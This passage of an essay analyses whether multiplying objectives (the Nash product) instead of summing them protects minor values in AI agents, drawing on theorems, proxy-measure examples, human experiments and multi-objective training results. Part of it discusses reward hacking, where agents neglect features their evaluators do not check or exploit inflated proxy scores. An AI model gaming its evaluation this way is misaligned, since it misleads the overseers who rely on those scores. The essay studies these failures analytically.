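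Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimization drives omitted features to their lowest level, and their theorem therefore still applies. It covers any continuous objective that rises with every listed feature, as the Nash product does wherever all the gains are positive. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, so the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective.

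Suppose no level can fall below zero, and the objective gives ad revenue a weight of 0.9 and engagement quality a weight of 0.1. Maximizing the weighted sum gives about 9.9 units of revenue and 1.1 of engagement quality. Maximizing the Nash product, with fallbacks of zero, gives about 9.5 and 3.2. The Nash product nearly triples engagement quality, but diversity and well-being are zero under both methods because the objective leaves them out.

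The loss depends on what the omitted features are worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large if an omitted feature can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Neth objects that this second condition rules out every value function with a lower limit, and proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted feature is now above its lowest level, and that every feasible world with that feature at its lowest level would be worse than the present one. If so, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start.

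If someone's true values form a product that is zero whenever any feature is at its lowest level, Actual Balance holds as long as every feature of the present world is above that level. An incomplete list of features is therefore most dangerous for people with multiplicative values, because losing one feature reduces the whole product to zero.

A component can also be partly missing. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an AI agent that divides its effort among several features of its work, only some of which its evaluators check. The agent's weight on each feature is a mixture of the evaluators' weight and the proper one. They prove that unchecked features tend to get too little effort, even if effort on every feature has diminishing returns. Effort on other features may improve some of the unchecked ones, as when careful reasoning improves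 both accuracy and coherence, but this only reduces the shortfall.

In the budget example, suppose the mixture is half and half, and the evaluators give wilderness no weight. Wilderness's weight falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and its share of the money under the Nash product falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. If the agent instead maximized the weighted sum of the shares' square roots, and the evaluators weighted welfare and knowledge two to one, wilderness's share would fall from 2.2 percent to 0.5 percent.

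Wrong weights also do less harm under the product than under a weighted sum, as long as every component is included. In Cross and colleagues' example, people value 2*a* + *b* but the agent maximizes *a* + 2*b*, so people get 1 out of a possible 2. If the agent used its weights as exponents, it would put a third of the budget into *a*, and people would get 1.33. Their theorem implies that the potential damage from wrong trade-offs depends on the worst point of the Pareto frontier. The Nash solution stays away from the ends of the frontier unless some weight is close to zero.

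When an objective omits components of value, limiting the agent's capabilities may help more than changing the formula. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people value. Choosing a product over a sum adds very little such information. But the paper also proves that a modest amount can be enough to improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited.

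Cross and colleagues similarly favour designs such as "quantilizers", which choose from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one. Suppose an agent divides a budget among welfare, knowledge and wilderness, but counts only the total spent on the first two. On average, wilderness gets a third of the budget if the agent picks a division at random, about 2.5 percent if it picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of divisions, and nothing if it maximizes.

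Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the agent change two features at a time and hold the others constant. The two are those where a little more would currently do the most and the least good for its cost. If people keep updating the pair, the process converges on the best state. With logarithmic values and a fixed budget, this means moving money from the component with the smallest ratio of weight to gain to the one with the largest, which leads to the Nash solution. The people updating the pair need the complete list of features, even though the agent doesn't. Neth points out that people leave features out largely because they can't measure them.

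### A component with a faulty measure

Suppose the agent measures wilderness by the green area in satellite images. A dollar spent on restoring habitat raises the score by 1, while a dollar spent on artificial turf raises it by 10. The agent therefore spends wilderness's whole budget on turf and restores no habitat. The score is ten times what habitat would have earned at every budget, so by scale invariance the Nash solution still gives wilderness a tenth of the money.

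The product rule at least limits the effect of the error. Under a weighted sum, the inflated score would work like the tenfold rescaling of wilderness, and the agent would spend the entire budget on turf.

The product rule gives weaker protection when the exaggeration applies to only one plan. Suppose the usual division gives welfare 0.6, knowledge 0.3 and wilderness 0.1. Another plan cuts welfare to 0.42, leaves knowledge at 0.3 and adds no real wilderness, but gets ten times the usual wilderness score. The false score multiplies the product by 1.26 and the loss of welfare multiplies it by 0.81, so the product rises slightly and the agent chooses this plan. It gives up 30 percent of welfare's gain for wilderness that doesn't exist. If the exaggeration were a millionfold, the agent would accept a loss of almost 90 percent.

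An error in scoring a single outcome can be enough to make an agent choose it. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with four possible switch settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent agrees with people about the other three settings but gives the crash the highest score, so optimizing leads to the crash. Multiplying can prevent this if another component scores the crash correctly. For example, if the crash has a safety score of zero, its combined score is also zero.

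Whether more optimization helps depends on where extreme scores come from. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for objectives that measure a goal with some error. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, choosing higher-scoring options keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of an extreme wilderness score on the other components, but it doesn't change how options rank within wilderness. The agent therefore still spends the money for wilderness on whichever option scores highest.

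Rewarding a means can have a similar effect. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that reaches its goal gets a large reward but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective also gives a small reward for a step on the way to the goal, the agent can earn a higher average reward by staying at that step. Likewise, an agent whose wilderness score rises slightly with the money in a conservation fund might keep saving and never restore any wilderness.

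An agent can protect itself to some extent by multiplying several measures of the same component. Suppose it measures wilderness by green area and by bird counts, with a weight of 0.05 on each, and that turf adds nothing to the bird count. If a fraction *r* of the money for wilderness goes to habitat, the bird score is proportional to *r* and the green score to *r* + 10(1 − *r*), or 10 − 9*r*. The product *r*(10 − 9*r*) is highest when *r* is 5/9, so more than half of the money goes to habitat. If the agent averaged the two scores instead, all the money would go to turf.

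Neth mentions a related machine learning technique, requiring good results on a whole set of measures, and warns that the set may still miss something important. Multiplying the measures also fails if some trick raises both scores as much as restoring habitat would, with a tenth of the resources.

### Features that are worthless alone

Some values are conjunctive, meaning an outcome is worthless unless it has all of several features. Suppose someone needs two lost pieces to complete a puzzle. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding both is the product of the separate chances. A plan with chances of 0.9 and 0.2 succeeds 18 percent of the time, while one with two chances of 0.5 succeeds 25 percent of the time. Adding the chances would give 1.1 and 1.0, wrongly ranking the first plan higher.

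Unequal weights make little sense here, because a necessary feature isn't a minor one. With exponents of 0.9 and 0.1, the uneven search would score 0.77 and the even one 0.5, although the even search is more likely to succeed.

The standard Nash rule can also go wrong when the chances are linked. If a coin toss determines which of the two pieces turns up, each has a chance of 0.5 and the product is 0.25, the same as for the two independent searches, but there is no chance of finding both. An agent with conjunctive values should therefore multiply within each outcome before averaging, rather than averaging first as the Nash rule does.

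A product of many factors is also hard to keep high. Forethought's essay on the long-run future calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90 percent. If value is the product of ten equal factors, each has to reach about 0.93 for a mostly great future and 0.99 for a eutopia.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 can't represent futures with negative value, which humanity could easily produce. If happiness and freedom are the factors, an empty universe and one full of miserable slaves both score zero. A sum can give the second universe a negative value. An agent that multiplies needs another way to rank outcomes worse than nothing.

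An agent that knows its values are conjunctive can multiply the features directly. Bargaining between value systems that each leave out a feature is less reliable. Suppose a life is worthwhile only if it is both happy and varied. One system counts happy lives and the other counts varied lives, and they have equal weights and enough resources for 60 lives with one of these qualities. Those resources could produce 30 happy but monotonous lives and 30 varied but unhappy ones, for a product of 30 × 30 = 900. If a life with both qualities takes three times the resources, they could produce only 20, for a product of 20 × 20 = 400. The Nash solution is therefore 60 lives that are worthless by the original standard. It would favor lives with both qualities only if each took less than twice the resources of a life with one.

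The bargain works better when the systems have more in common. Suppose a good life requires happiness, excitement, company and meaning, and each of four systems leaves out a different one. A life without excitement satisfies only the system that leaves out excitement, while a complete life satisfies all four. The Nash solution is to create complete lives unless they take more than four times the resources of lives with three of the features. But if all four systems leave out the same feature, none of them has a reason to bargain for it.

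### A claim that costs too much

Some components need a large investment before they benefit at all. Suppose a nature reserve that costs less than 0.3 of the budget is too small to sustain any wildlife, and that above this level wilderness's utility is its share minus 0.3. If the agent can't use lotteries, every option that gives wilderness 0.3 or less has a product of zero. The agent therefore has to spend 0.3 on wilderness before it divides the other 0.7 in proportion to the components' weights. Wilderness gets 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37 of the budget, despite its weight of 0.1.

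Lowering the weight barely helps, since wilderness would still get 0.307 of the budget with a weight of 0.01. If the reserve needed 0.9 of the budget, wilderness would get 0.91 with a weight of 0.1.

With a lottery, wilderness needs much less of the budget on average. The best lottery gives it a 10 percent chance of the whole budget, for an expected utility of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, exactly what it gets from a guaranteed 0.37 of the budget. Welfare and knowledge together then average 0.9 of the budget instead of 0.63, so without the lottery they get 30 percent less. If the threshold applies to each year's spending separately, an agent with ten yearly budgets could get the same result without chance by giving wilderness the whole budget in one of the ten years.

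Whether wilderness should have such a claim depends on what its weight entitles it to. In the moral marketplace of Kaczmarek and colleagues, a weight of 0.1 is a right to a tenth of the resources, so wilderness wouldn't be entitled to 0.37. It could get more only through saving, trading or gambling with its tenth. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this proportional way. The Nash floor instead guarantees a component a share of what it could achieve, however much the other components lose. That may be reasonable for a value the agent considers essential, but not for a minor one that takes a lot of resources to satisfy.

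The agent could drop any component that needs a share of the budget greater than, say, twice its weight. Wilderness would then get 0.28 of the budget if it needed at least 0.2, but nothing if it needed slightly more. This brings back the kind of abrupt switch that makes the weighted sum unattractive.

The product also protects values that an agent would rather not have. Suppose a person puts a weight of 0.99 on other people's welfare and 0.01 on revenge, and revenge's utility is 1 minus welfare's. Maximizing the weighted sum gives revenge nothing, but the Nash solution sets welfare at 0.99 and revenge at 0.01. If the agent controls a galaxy's resources, even a thousandth of them can support a great deal of cruelty.

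Nash's axioms allow the person to give revenge a weight of zero, but the person must decide that it deserves none before multiplying. They could also list each potential victim as a component whose fallback is to suffer no harm. The rule would then exclude any plan that harms a victim, but it would also exclude many ordinary projects that leave someone slightly worse off. A less drastic answer is to satisfy the desire with little loss to the other components, perhaps through fiction, if fiction really does satisfy it.

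### Diminishing returns as an alternative

Many people who want to spread resources across several values see no need for bargaining, because they think each value has diminishing returns and a weighted sum will spread the resources anyway. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, gives diminishing returns as one reason for dividing its money among several worldviews. It thinks it can transform a number of causes, but that returns would diminish rapidly if it put everything into one. Uncertainty about which cause is best doesn't justify spreading on its own. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* points out that the average of a linear objective is still linear, so an uncertain donor with such an objective should give everything to the cause that is best in expectation.

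With fixed weights, fixed fallbacks and no lotteries, the Nash rule ranks options that leave every component above its fallback exactly as a weighted sum would. Taking the logarithm of the Nash product gives that sum, with log(*uᵢ* − *dᵢ*) as each component's utility, so each component has diminishing returns. Under these conditions, an observer couldn't tell from an agent's choices whether it was using the Nash rule or adding up these utilities.

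The two views still differ about why returns diminish. Someone who adds the components treats diminishing returns as a fact about wilderness, such as the first forest mattering more than the tenth. Those returns could follow a square root instead of a logarithm, although the result would then depend on the units. The Nash rule always takes the logarithm of a component's utility, whatever shape that utility already has, which makes the rule scale invariant.

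Diminishing returns in wilderness raise its share of the budget under the weighted sum but lower it under the Nash solution. Suppose the utilities of wilderness, welfare and knowledge are all linear in their shares. The weighted sum then gives wilderness nothing, and the Nash solution gives it 10 percent. If wilderness's utility is instead the square root of its share, the weighted sum gives it about 0.7 percent and the Nash solution 5.3 percent.

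The size of the budget can also matter, because diminishing returns are a good reason for a large foundation to spread its money but not for a small donor to do so. In the earlier case, other people have already spent 1,000 units each on welfare, knowledge and wilderness. Suppose value depends on the logarithm of each total. A donor who adds up these values with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives wilderness nothing until the donation exceeds 7,000 units. A donor who applies the Nash rule to the gains from their own spending gives wilderness about a tenth of a small donation and about 13 percent of a donation of 7,000 units.

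The views differ more sharply over lotteries. Suppose an agent must choose between giving wilderness a guaranteed 0.0001 of the budget and a gamble that pays it 0.1 but has a one in a billion chance of paying nothing. The other components get the same either way. An agent that adds logarithms averages them over the possible outcomes, so it rejects the gamble because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An agent that follows the Nash rule averages wilderness's utility before taking the logarithm, so it accepts the gamble.

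People who prefer adding can avoid this result by adding a small constant to the gain before taking the logarithm, as UNDP adds a year to everyone's schooling. But the marginal value of wilderness is then finite even at zero, so wilderness can still end up with nothing. It gets none of the budget if, for example, the constant is 0.12 for wilderness and zero for the other components. Using a square root instead of a logarithm avoids both problems, because the square root is finite at zero but infinitely steep there. However, the resulting rule is not scale invariant.

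The equivalence also fails if the agent recalculates its fallbacks whenever its options change. When the rat experiment was added to Abdullah's list of proposals, the worst-case fallback changed, and he switched from eradicating a disease to cash transfers. No sum of fixed utility functions can produce that switch, because adding an option doesn't change the scores of the old ones. Abdullah can prevent the switch by fixing his fallbacks in advance, but unless he uses lotteries, he will then choose exactly as someone with logarithmic utilities would.

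## Tests with human judges and in machine learning

An experiment on people's choices can't easily distinguish the Nash rule from a sum of logarithms, but it can show whether people prefer the option that maximizes the product to the one that maximizes a plain sum. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested this directly in *Intuitions of Compromise*. The only earlier comparison they know of is a 1993 study by Ken Binmore and colleagues, which found that it was harder to push people toward the option with the highest sum than toward the one with the highest product. Machine learning researchers have used the product to train one neural network on several objectives at once.

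### A compromise between three groups

Participants in the 2024 study imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. The proposals would help three equally large groups by different amounts, by shortening waits or journeys, lengthening lives or lowering the cost of a medical visit. Participants had to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, a proposal lowers the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the others, while another lowers it by $51 for everyone. The first has a higher total than the second, 203 against 153, but a lower product, 10,201 against 132,651. The third proposal is worse by both measures.

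The study had four conditions, each with 102 American adults. One group saw a chart in which the area of each proposal's bars represented the sum. A second saw a three-dimensional chart in which the volume of each proposal's box represented the product. A third saw both charts, and a fourth saw only the text. In each condition, the participants gave 216 answers to scenarios where the two rules disagreed.

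| Charts shown | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite | Chose the third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |

Participants favored the product over the sum by a wide margin in every condition, and support for the product was highest with the chart that pictured the sum. Without a chart, many participants probably found the task confusing. When the two rules agreed on the best proposal, only 42 percent of the answers given without a chart matched it, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

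However, these answers support equality as much as they support the product. Every outcome in these scenarios was 1, 51 or 101. With equal groups and those numbers, the sum and the product strictly disagree only when the sum favours giving 101 to two groups and 1 to the third, while the product favours giving 51 to all three. Anyone who likes equal treatment, or who wants to help the worst-off group, would also choose the equal split. So would someone who adds up the square roots of the benefits, which total about 21.4 for the equal split and about 21.1 for the uneven one.

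Moore and colleagues partly address this with other comparisons. The product also beat the sum in scenarios where outcomes could be any whole number from 1 to 101. Participants preferred the product to the rule that helps the worst-off group as much as possible. They also preferred it to a sum with a penalty for inequality, at every size of penalty for which the two rules disagreed. But the study doesn't rule out a sum with diminishing returns.

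No group in the study had a low weight, so the results don't show how much people would protect a small group. The weighted product might not protect one much. If the group that saves $1 had 10 percent of the people and the other two had 45 percent each, the uneven proposal, which most participants rejected, would score 101^0.9, or about 64, against 51 for the equal split.

Applying these results to the values of one agent requires a further inference. Members of a group can object to unfair treatment, but values such as welfare and wilderness can't, and the word "compromise" prompts participants to think about what everyone could accept. Moore and colleagues point out that the same formulas apply to someone who wants a burger but worries about animals, though the assumptions behind the formulas may not. Their results are good evidence that people dislike sacrificing one group for a higher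 total, but weak evidence about how a person should balance moral concerns that don't represent separate people.

The study also measured how often the rules disagree in existing datasets. Value Kaleidoscope lists the values that bear on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to lie to protect a friend, so it is closer to the position of a single agent. The sum and the product gave different verdicts in 1,521 of its 98,694 cases, or about 1.5 percent, and in 0.7 percent of cases in data from the Moral Machine experiment on life-and-death choices by driverless cars. The choice of rule may therefore matter little when an agent only has to support or oppose an action, and more when it divides resources.

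The researchers also gave the scenarios to language models. The best of them, a 2023 version of GPT-4, chose the proposal with the highest product even more often than people did. But when the two rules agreed on the best proposal, it did no better than chance at finding it in three of the four conditions, at least in the scenarios with outcomes of 1, 51 and 101. These models are now long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

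### Bargaining over the next training step

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them in small steps. Each objective has a gradient, which points in the direction of change that would improve the objective fastest. The gradient's length measures how fast the objective would improve. If a network has several objectives, their gradients usually point in different directions, and the simplest way to combine them is to add them. An objective with a long gradient then largely determines the step.

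*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) proposed Nash-MTL, which treats each update to the parameters as a bargaining problem between the objectives. The feasible set contains every change to the parameters up to a certain length, and the fallback is to change nothing. An objective's gain from a change Δ is the inner product of its gradient and Δ (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates). For a small change, this is approximately how much the objective improves.

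Write *gᵢ* for the gradient of objective *i*. With equal weights, the best step maximizes

log(g₁ · Δ) + log(g₂ · Δ) + … + log(gₙ · Δ).

At the best step of the permitted length, turning Δ slightly can't raise this score. The score must therefore rise fastest in the direction of Δ itself. That direction is

g₁/(g₁ · Δ) + g₂/(g₂ · Δ) + … + gₙ/(gₙ · Δ),

so the best step is a weighted sum of the gradients. Since only the direction matters for now, we can choose the length of Δ so that the weight on each gradient is exactly *αᵢ* = 1/(*gᵢ* · Δ). Substituting Δ = *α₁g₁* + … + *αₙgₙ* into this gives

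αᵢ(Gα)ᵢ = 1 for every objective i,

where *G* is the table of inner products between the gradients and *α* is the list of weights. The network solves these equations for the weights, then takes a step of suitable length in the resulting direction.

When two gradients are perpendicular, their inner product is zero and each weight is 1 divided by the length of its gradient. For gradients of length 10 and 1, the weights are 0.1 and 1. Each gradient then contributes a movement of length 1, so the step points halfway between them. Each objective gets about 71 percent of the improvement that a step of the same length in its own best direction would give. Adding the gradients without weights would give the first objective 99.5 percent of its best improvement and the second only 10 percent.

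An older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In this example its weights are about 0.01 and 0.99, which give the first objective 10 percent of its best improvement and the second 99.5 percent. The two absolute improvements are then equal, so MGDA gives the egalitarian solution to the same bargain, while adding the gradients gives the utilitarian one. Nash-MTL lies between them and is the only one of the three whose direction doesn't change when one objective's score is multiplied by ten.

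The more the gradients conflict, the less each objective improves. With two objectives, the Nash step always bisects the angle between the gradients. At an angle of 150 degrees, each objective gets about 26 percent of its best improvement. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no step improves both objectives.

Navon and colleagues report that Nash-MTL achieved the best results at the time on several benchmarks. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining*, later used the same equations to combine "experts", the specialized parts of some large networks. Each expert in effect pulls a shared set of parameters toward its own, and the fallback is to leave the shared set unchanged. They report that this method consistently outperformed other ways of merging experts, including in models with 14 and 16 billion parameters.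 Both methods treat all the bargainers as equally important, so their success doesn't show that the product protects a minor objective.

Replacing the 1 on the right of the equations with the objective's weight, *wᵢ*, extends them to unequal weights. If the gradients are perpendicular, each objective then gets a fraction √*wᵢ* of its best improvement. An objective with a weight of 0.1 would get about 32 percent, well above its guaranteed minimum of 10 percent.

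*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* develops an unequal bargain of this kind for networks with one main task and several auxiliary ones. The auxiliary tasks are there to help the network learn the main one, so training would still succeed if an auxiliary task stopped improving and the main task did better as a result. Performance on the main task alone would therefore be the wrong test for an agent that cares about wilderness for its own sake.

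### A fair step and a lopsided result

Nash-MTL always uses the current network as its fallback, so the fallback resets after every step. The method therefore divides each new improvement fairly but doesn't correct an unfair starting point.

In a simple example, two components with equal weights divide a budget of 1, and each has a utility equal to its share. The parameters are the two shares. The gradients of the two utilities are perpendicular and equally long, so each step raises both shares equally until the budget is spent. If both shares start at zero, each component ends with half. If the first component starts with 0.6 and the rest is unspent, the shares end at 0.8 and 0.2. If the first component starts with the whole budget, no step can help the second without hurting the first, so the shares don't change. A network's training can likewise stop at any point on the Pareto frontier,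 including one where a component has nothing.

Even from a fair start, Nash-MTL's steps may not lead to the Nash solution for the whole problem. In Garrido-Merchán's example, the second component's utility was the square root of its share, and the Nash solution gave it a third of the budget. Under Nash-MTL, the square root changes only the length of the second gradient, and length doesn't affect the step when the gradients are perpendicular. If both components start with almost nothing, each therefore ends up with about half the budget.

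The result also depends on how the network represents the shares. If the second parameter were twice the second component's share, equal steps in the two parameters would add only half as much to the second share as to the first. The second component would then end up with a third of the budget. Because Nash-MTL limits the length of a step, it depends on the units of the parameters, though not on the units of the objectives.

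In practice, training estimates a network's gradients from a small batch of examples and takes steps of finite size, so a step that should improve every objective slightly can make one of them worse. Only experiments can show how often this happens and whether the declines add up.

### Three objectives for a language model

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) studied language models trained on several objectives through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The current version compares ten methods, including Nash-MTL. They define interference as one objective falling substantially from its peak while another improves.

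In the main test, small models solved mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set. The objectives were accuracy, clarity and conciseness, weighted equally. An answer counted as clear if it showed its steps and marked a final result, and as concise if it was shorter than the model's average answer so far during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reached a final accuracy of about 54 percent when trained for accuracy alone. When it was trained on a weighted sum of all three objectives, its accuracy peaked at about 50 percent and ended at 36 percent, while its answers shrank from 989 tokens (words or parts of words) to 113.

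Nash-MTL didn't prevent this. On a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, accuracy started at 0.48. Under Nash-MTL and eight of the other methods, it peaked between 0.53 and 0.58, then fell by 0.10 to 0.16 and ended below its starting point. The tenth method, PAMA, avoided most of the decline but hardly changed the model's answers. Most of these runs used a simple algorithm called REINFORCE. Lu and Jiang repeated the mathematics tests with GRPO, a newer algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and limits how much each one can change the model. Nash-MTL again failed to prevent interference on both Qwen2.5 models.

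The decline is surprising because the objectives' gradients rarely conflicted. They were mostly close to perpendicular or pointed in somewhat similar directions, so in theory Nash-MTL should improve all three objectives at every step. The model seems to matter more than the method. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only one of the ten methods showed interference under GRPO.

A second test used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. The three objectives were compliance with these instructions, conciseness and "helpfulness", measured as the number of words in the answer, up to 150. The table gives final scores for some of the methods on the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model. The last column is the geometric mean of the three average scores.

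| Method | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| COVER | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| MGDA | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Nash-MTL did slightly worse than the weighted sum, even when judged by the product of the final scores. Its helpfulness scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.31 against 0.03 for the weighted sum, so some must have been far below the average. MGDA had the highest geometric mean of the five methods, although it isn't designed to maximize a product. Choosing the fairest available update at each step of training can still lead to a lower final product than a different series of updates would.

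Smooth Tchebycheff is a softened form of the rule that helps the worst-off. It gradually shifts weight to whichever objectives are furthest below the best scores seen so far. Here it ended with one-token answers, which are as concise as possible but useless for the other objectives. The weight may have shifted too late, because once every answer has one token, the samples contain no multi-token answers for the extra weight to reward.

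COVER, Lu and Jiang's own method, raises the weight of an objective when that objective's reward is no longer closely linked to the combined score. In February, they called it CTWA and presented it as more effective than the alternatives. In the current version, they report that it usually does about as well as the weighted sum and helps only when an objective declines gradually.

All of these comparisons gave the objectives equal weights, so they don't show whether Nash-MTL can prevent the neglect of an objective with a low weight. The study did vary the weights in a plain sum on IFEval. With weights of 0.55 for helpfulness, 0.25 for constraint following and 0.20 for conciseness, conciseness scored 0.96, higher than with equal weights, while constraint following fell from 0.69 to 0.61. The lowest-weighted objective therefore still scored well under a plain sum. But this was an easy case,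 because a weight of 0.20 isn't very low and the model could satisfy both length objectives by writing about 150 words, as long as its earlier answers had been longer.

### Multiplying the rewards themselves

Nash-MTL multiplies the improvements from a single step. One could instead multiply the objectives' average rewards, measured from a fallback that stays fixed throughout training. None of the ten methods that Lu and Jiang compared does this, but one of their theorems helps show what it would do.

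According to the theorem, an idealized training step changes an objective's average reward on a prompt by approximately the step size times the covariance between that objective's reward and the combined score. The covariance is positive if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on the objective. If it is negative, the objective's average reward falls.

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, a long correct one and a short wrong one. If accuracy has a weight of 0.1 and conciseness 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.1 for the long answer and 0.9 for the short one, so the model gradually stops giving the correct answer.

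To maximize the Nash product of the average rewards, training would instead multiply each reward by its weight divided by its current average. If the model answers correctly 1 percent of the time, the long answer scores 0.1/0.01 = 10 and the short one scores 0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.91. Correct answers therefore become more common. Once 10 percent of its answers are correct, both answers score 1 and the model stops changing.

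The same protection holds for any number of answers and objectives on a single prompt, if the fallbacks are zero, no reward is negative and the minor objective's reward is always 0 or 1. Let the minor objective have weight *w* and average reward *p*.

1. The variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying this by *w*/*p* gives *w*(1 − *p*), which is the objective's own contribution to its covariance with the combined score.
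2. The covariance between its reward and another reward with average *q* is at least −*pq*, because the average of their product can't be negative. Dividing by *q* leaves at least −*p* times the other objective's weight. Since the other weights sum to 1 − *w*, they contribute at least −*p*(1 − *w*) in total.
3. The whole covariance is therefore at least *w*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *w*), which equals *w* − *p*.

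So the objective improves whenever its average reward is below its weight. This is the same as the Nash floor, since the highest possible average is 1. A plain sum doesn't guarantee this, because the objective's contribution shrinks toward zero along with *p*, and the other objectives can outweigh it at any level.

Real training might not achieve this. If 1 percent of the model's answers to a question are correct and it samples eight, all eight will be wrong 92 percent of the time. Training then has no correct answer to reinforce, however large a weight one would receive. When a correct answer does appear, its large weight could make training unstable.

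In another of Lu and Jiang's tests, one objective collapsed quickly. They trained a model to write short summaries that covered the main points and stayed faithful to a reference summary. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, the coverage score fell from 0.24 to 0.05, and the summaries shrank to about four tokens. With COVER, the score again ended at 0.05, even though coverage's share of the weight eventually rose from 33 to 68 percent. The score had fallen by nearly half in the first ten steps, when that share had reached only 35 percent. With the product and a fallback of zero, halving the score would have immediately doubled the multiplier on coverage. That might have been fast enough to prevent the collapse, but Lu and Jiang didn't test it.

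A product of averages over many prompts also allows the same trade as lotteries. An accuracy objective with a weight of 0.1 could receive its share if the model answered a tenth of the questions correctly and failed on the rest. If accuracy matters on every question, the trainer has to multiply within each question, which raises the same difficulties as multiplying within each outcome.

### A fallback reached by competition

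Foglia, Pisani and Colao (September 2026) use a fixed fallback in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*. Their method has two phases. In the first, each objective is assigned part of the network, and training adjusts only that part to improve that objective's score. This continues until the network is approximately at a competitive equilibrium, where changing one objective's part alone cannot improve its score. In the second phase, the scores at that equilibrium become the fallback, or disagreement point, and training adjusts the whole network to maximize the product of the improvements over those scores.

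This gives a calculated outcome for when there is no deal, which an agent balancing its own values usually lacks. But someone first has to decide which part of the network each objective controls, much as someone first has to divide the money in the moral marketplace.

The main experiment trained a network to solve an equation for the motion of a fluid. Its three objectives were to reduce the network's error on the left, in the centre and on the right of the region. The first phase took an average of about 36 of the 500 training steps. Foglia and colleagues compared the method with five alternatives, using ten random starts at each of three learning rates, which control the size of the steps. The method had the lowest total error at all three rates. At the highest rate, its error was 1.15, against 1.22 for the next best method, PCGrad, which removes the parts of gradients that conflict. At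 the lowest rate, its error was 1.33, against 2.09 for the next best, MultiAdam.

The new method was less successful with the hardest objective. Its largest error was always in the centre. At the lowest learning rate, that error averaged 0.87, while none of MultiAdam's three errors averaged more than 0.76. MultiAdam's largest error was also smaller than the new method's at the other two rates, though only slightly at the highest one. This is consistent with the Nash rule, which doesn't directly take into account how large the remaining errors are. A method can therefore have a good total under the rule and still do poorly on one objective. The three objectives had equal weights, and the comparison didn't include Nash-MTL.

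The method also weakens the strong pull from objectives that have gained little, which is the part of the rule that matters most for a minor value. The logarithm is undefined when an objective is at or below its fallback, which can easily happen during training, so Foglia and colleagues replace each gain with a smooth approximation that is always positive. With their settings, an objective that has gained nothing counts as if it had gained about 0.14, and its pull on the network is about 3.6 instead of unlimited. At a gain of 0.1, the pull is about 3.2 instead of 10.

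That keeps training stable, and for three equally important errors it may do little harm. But for an objective with a weight of 0.01, the pull at zero gain would be only about 0.036. An important objective could easily outweigh that pull and leave the minor one at or below its fallback, as could happen under a weighted sum.
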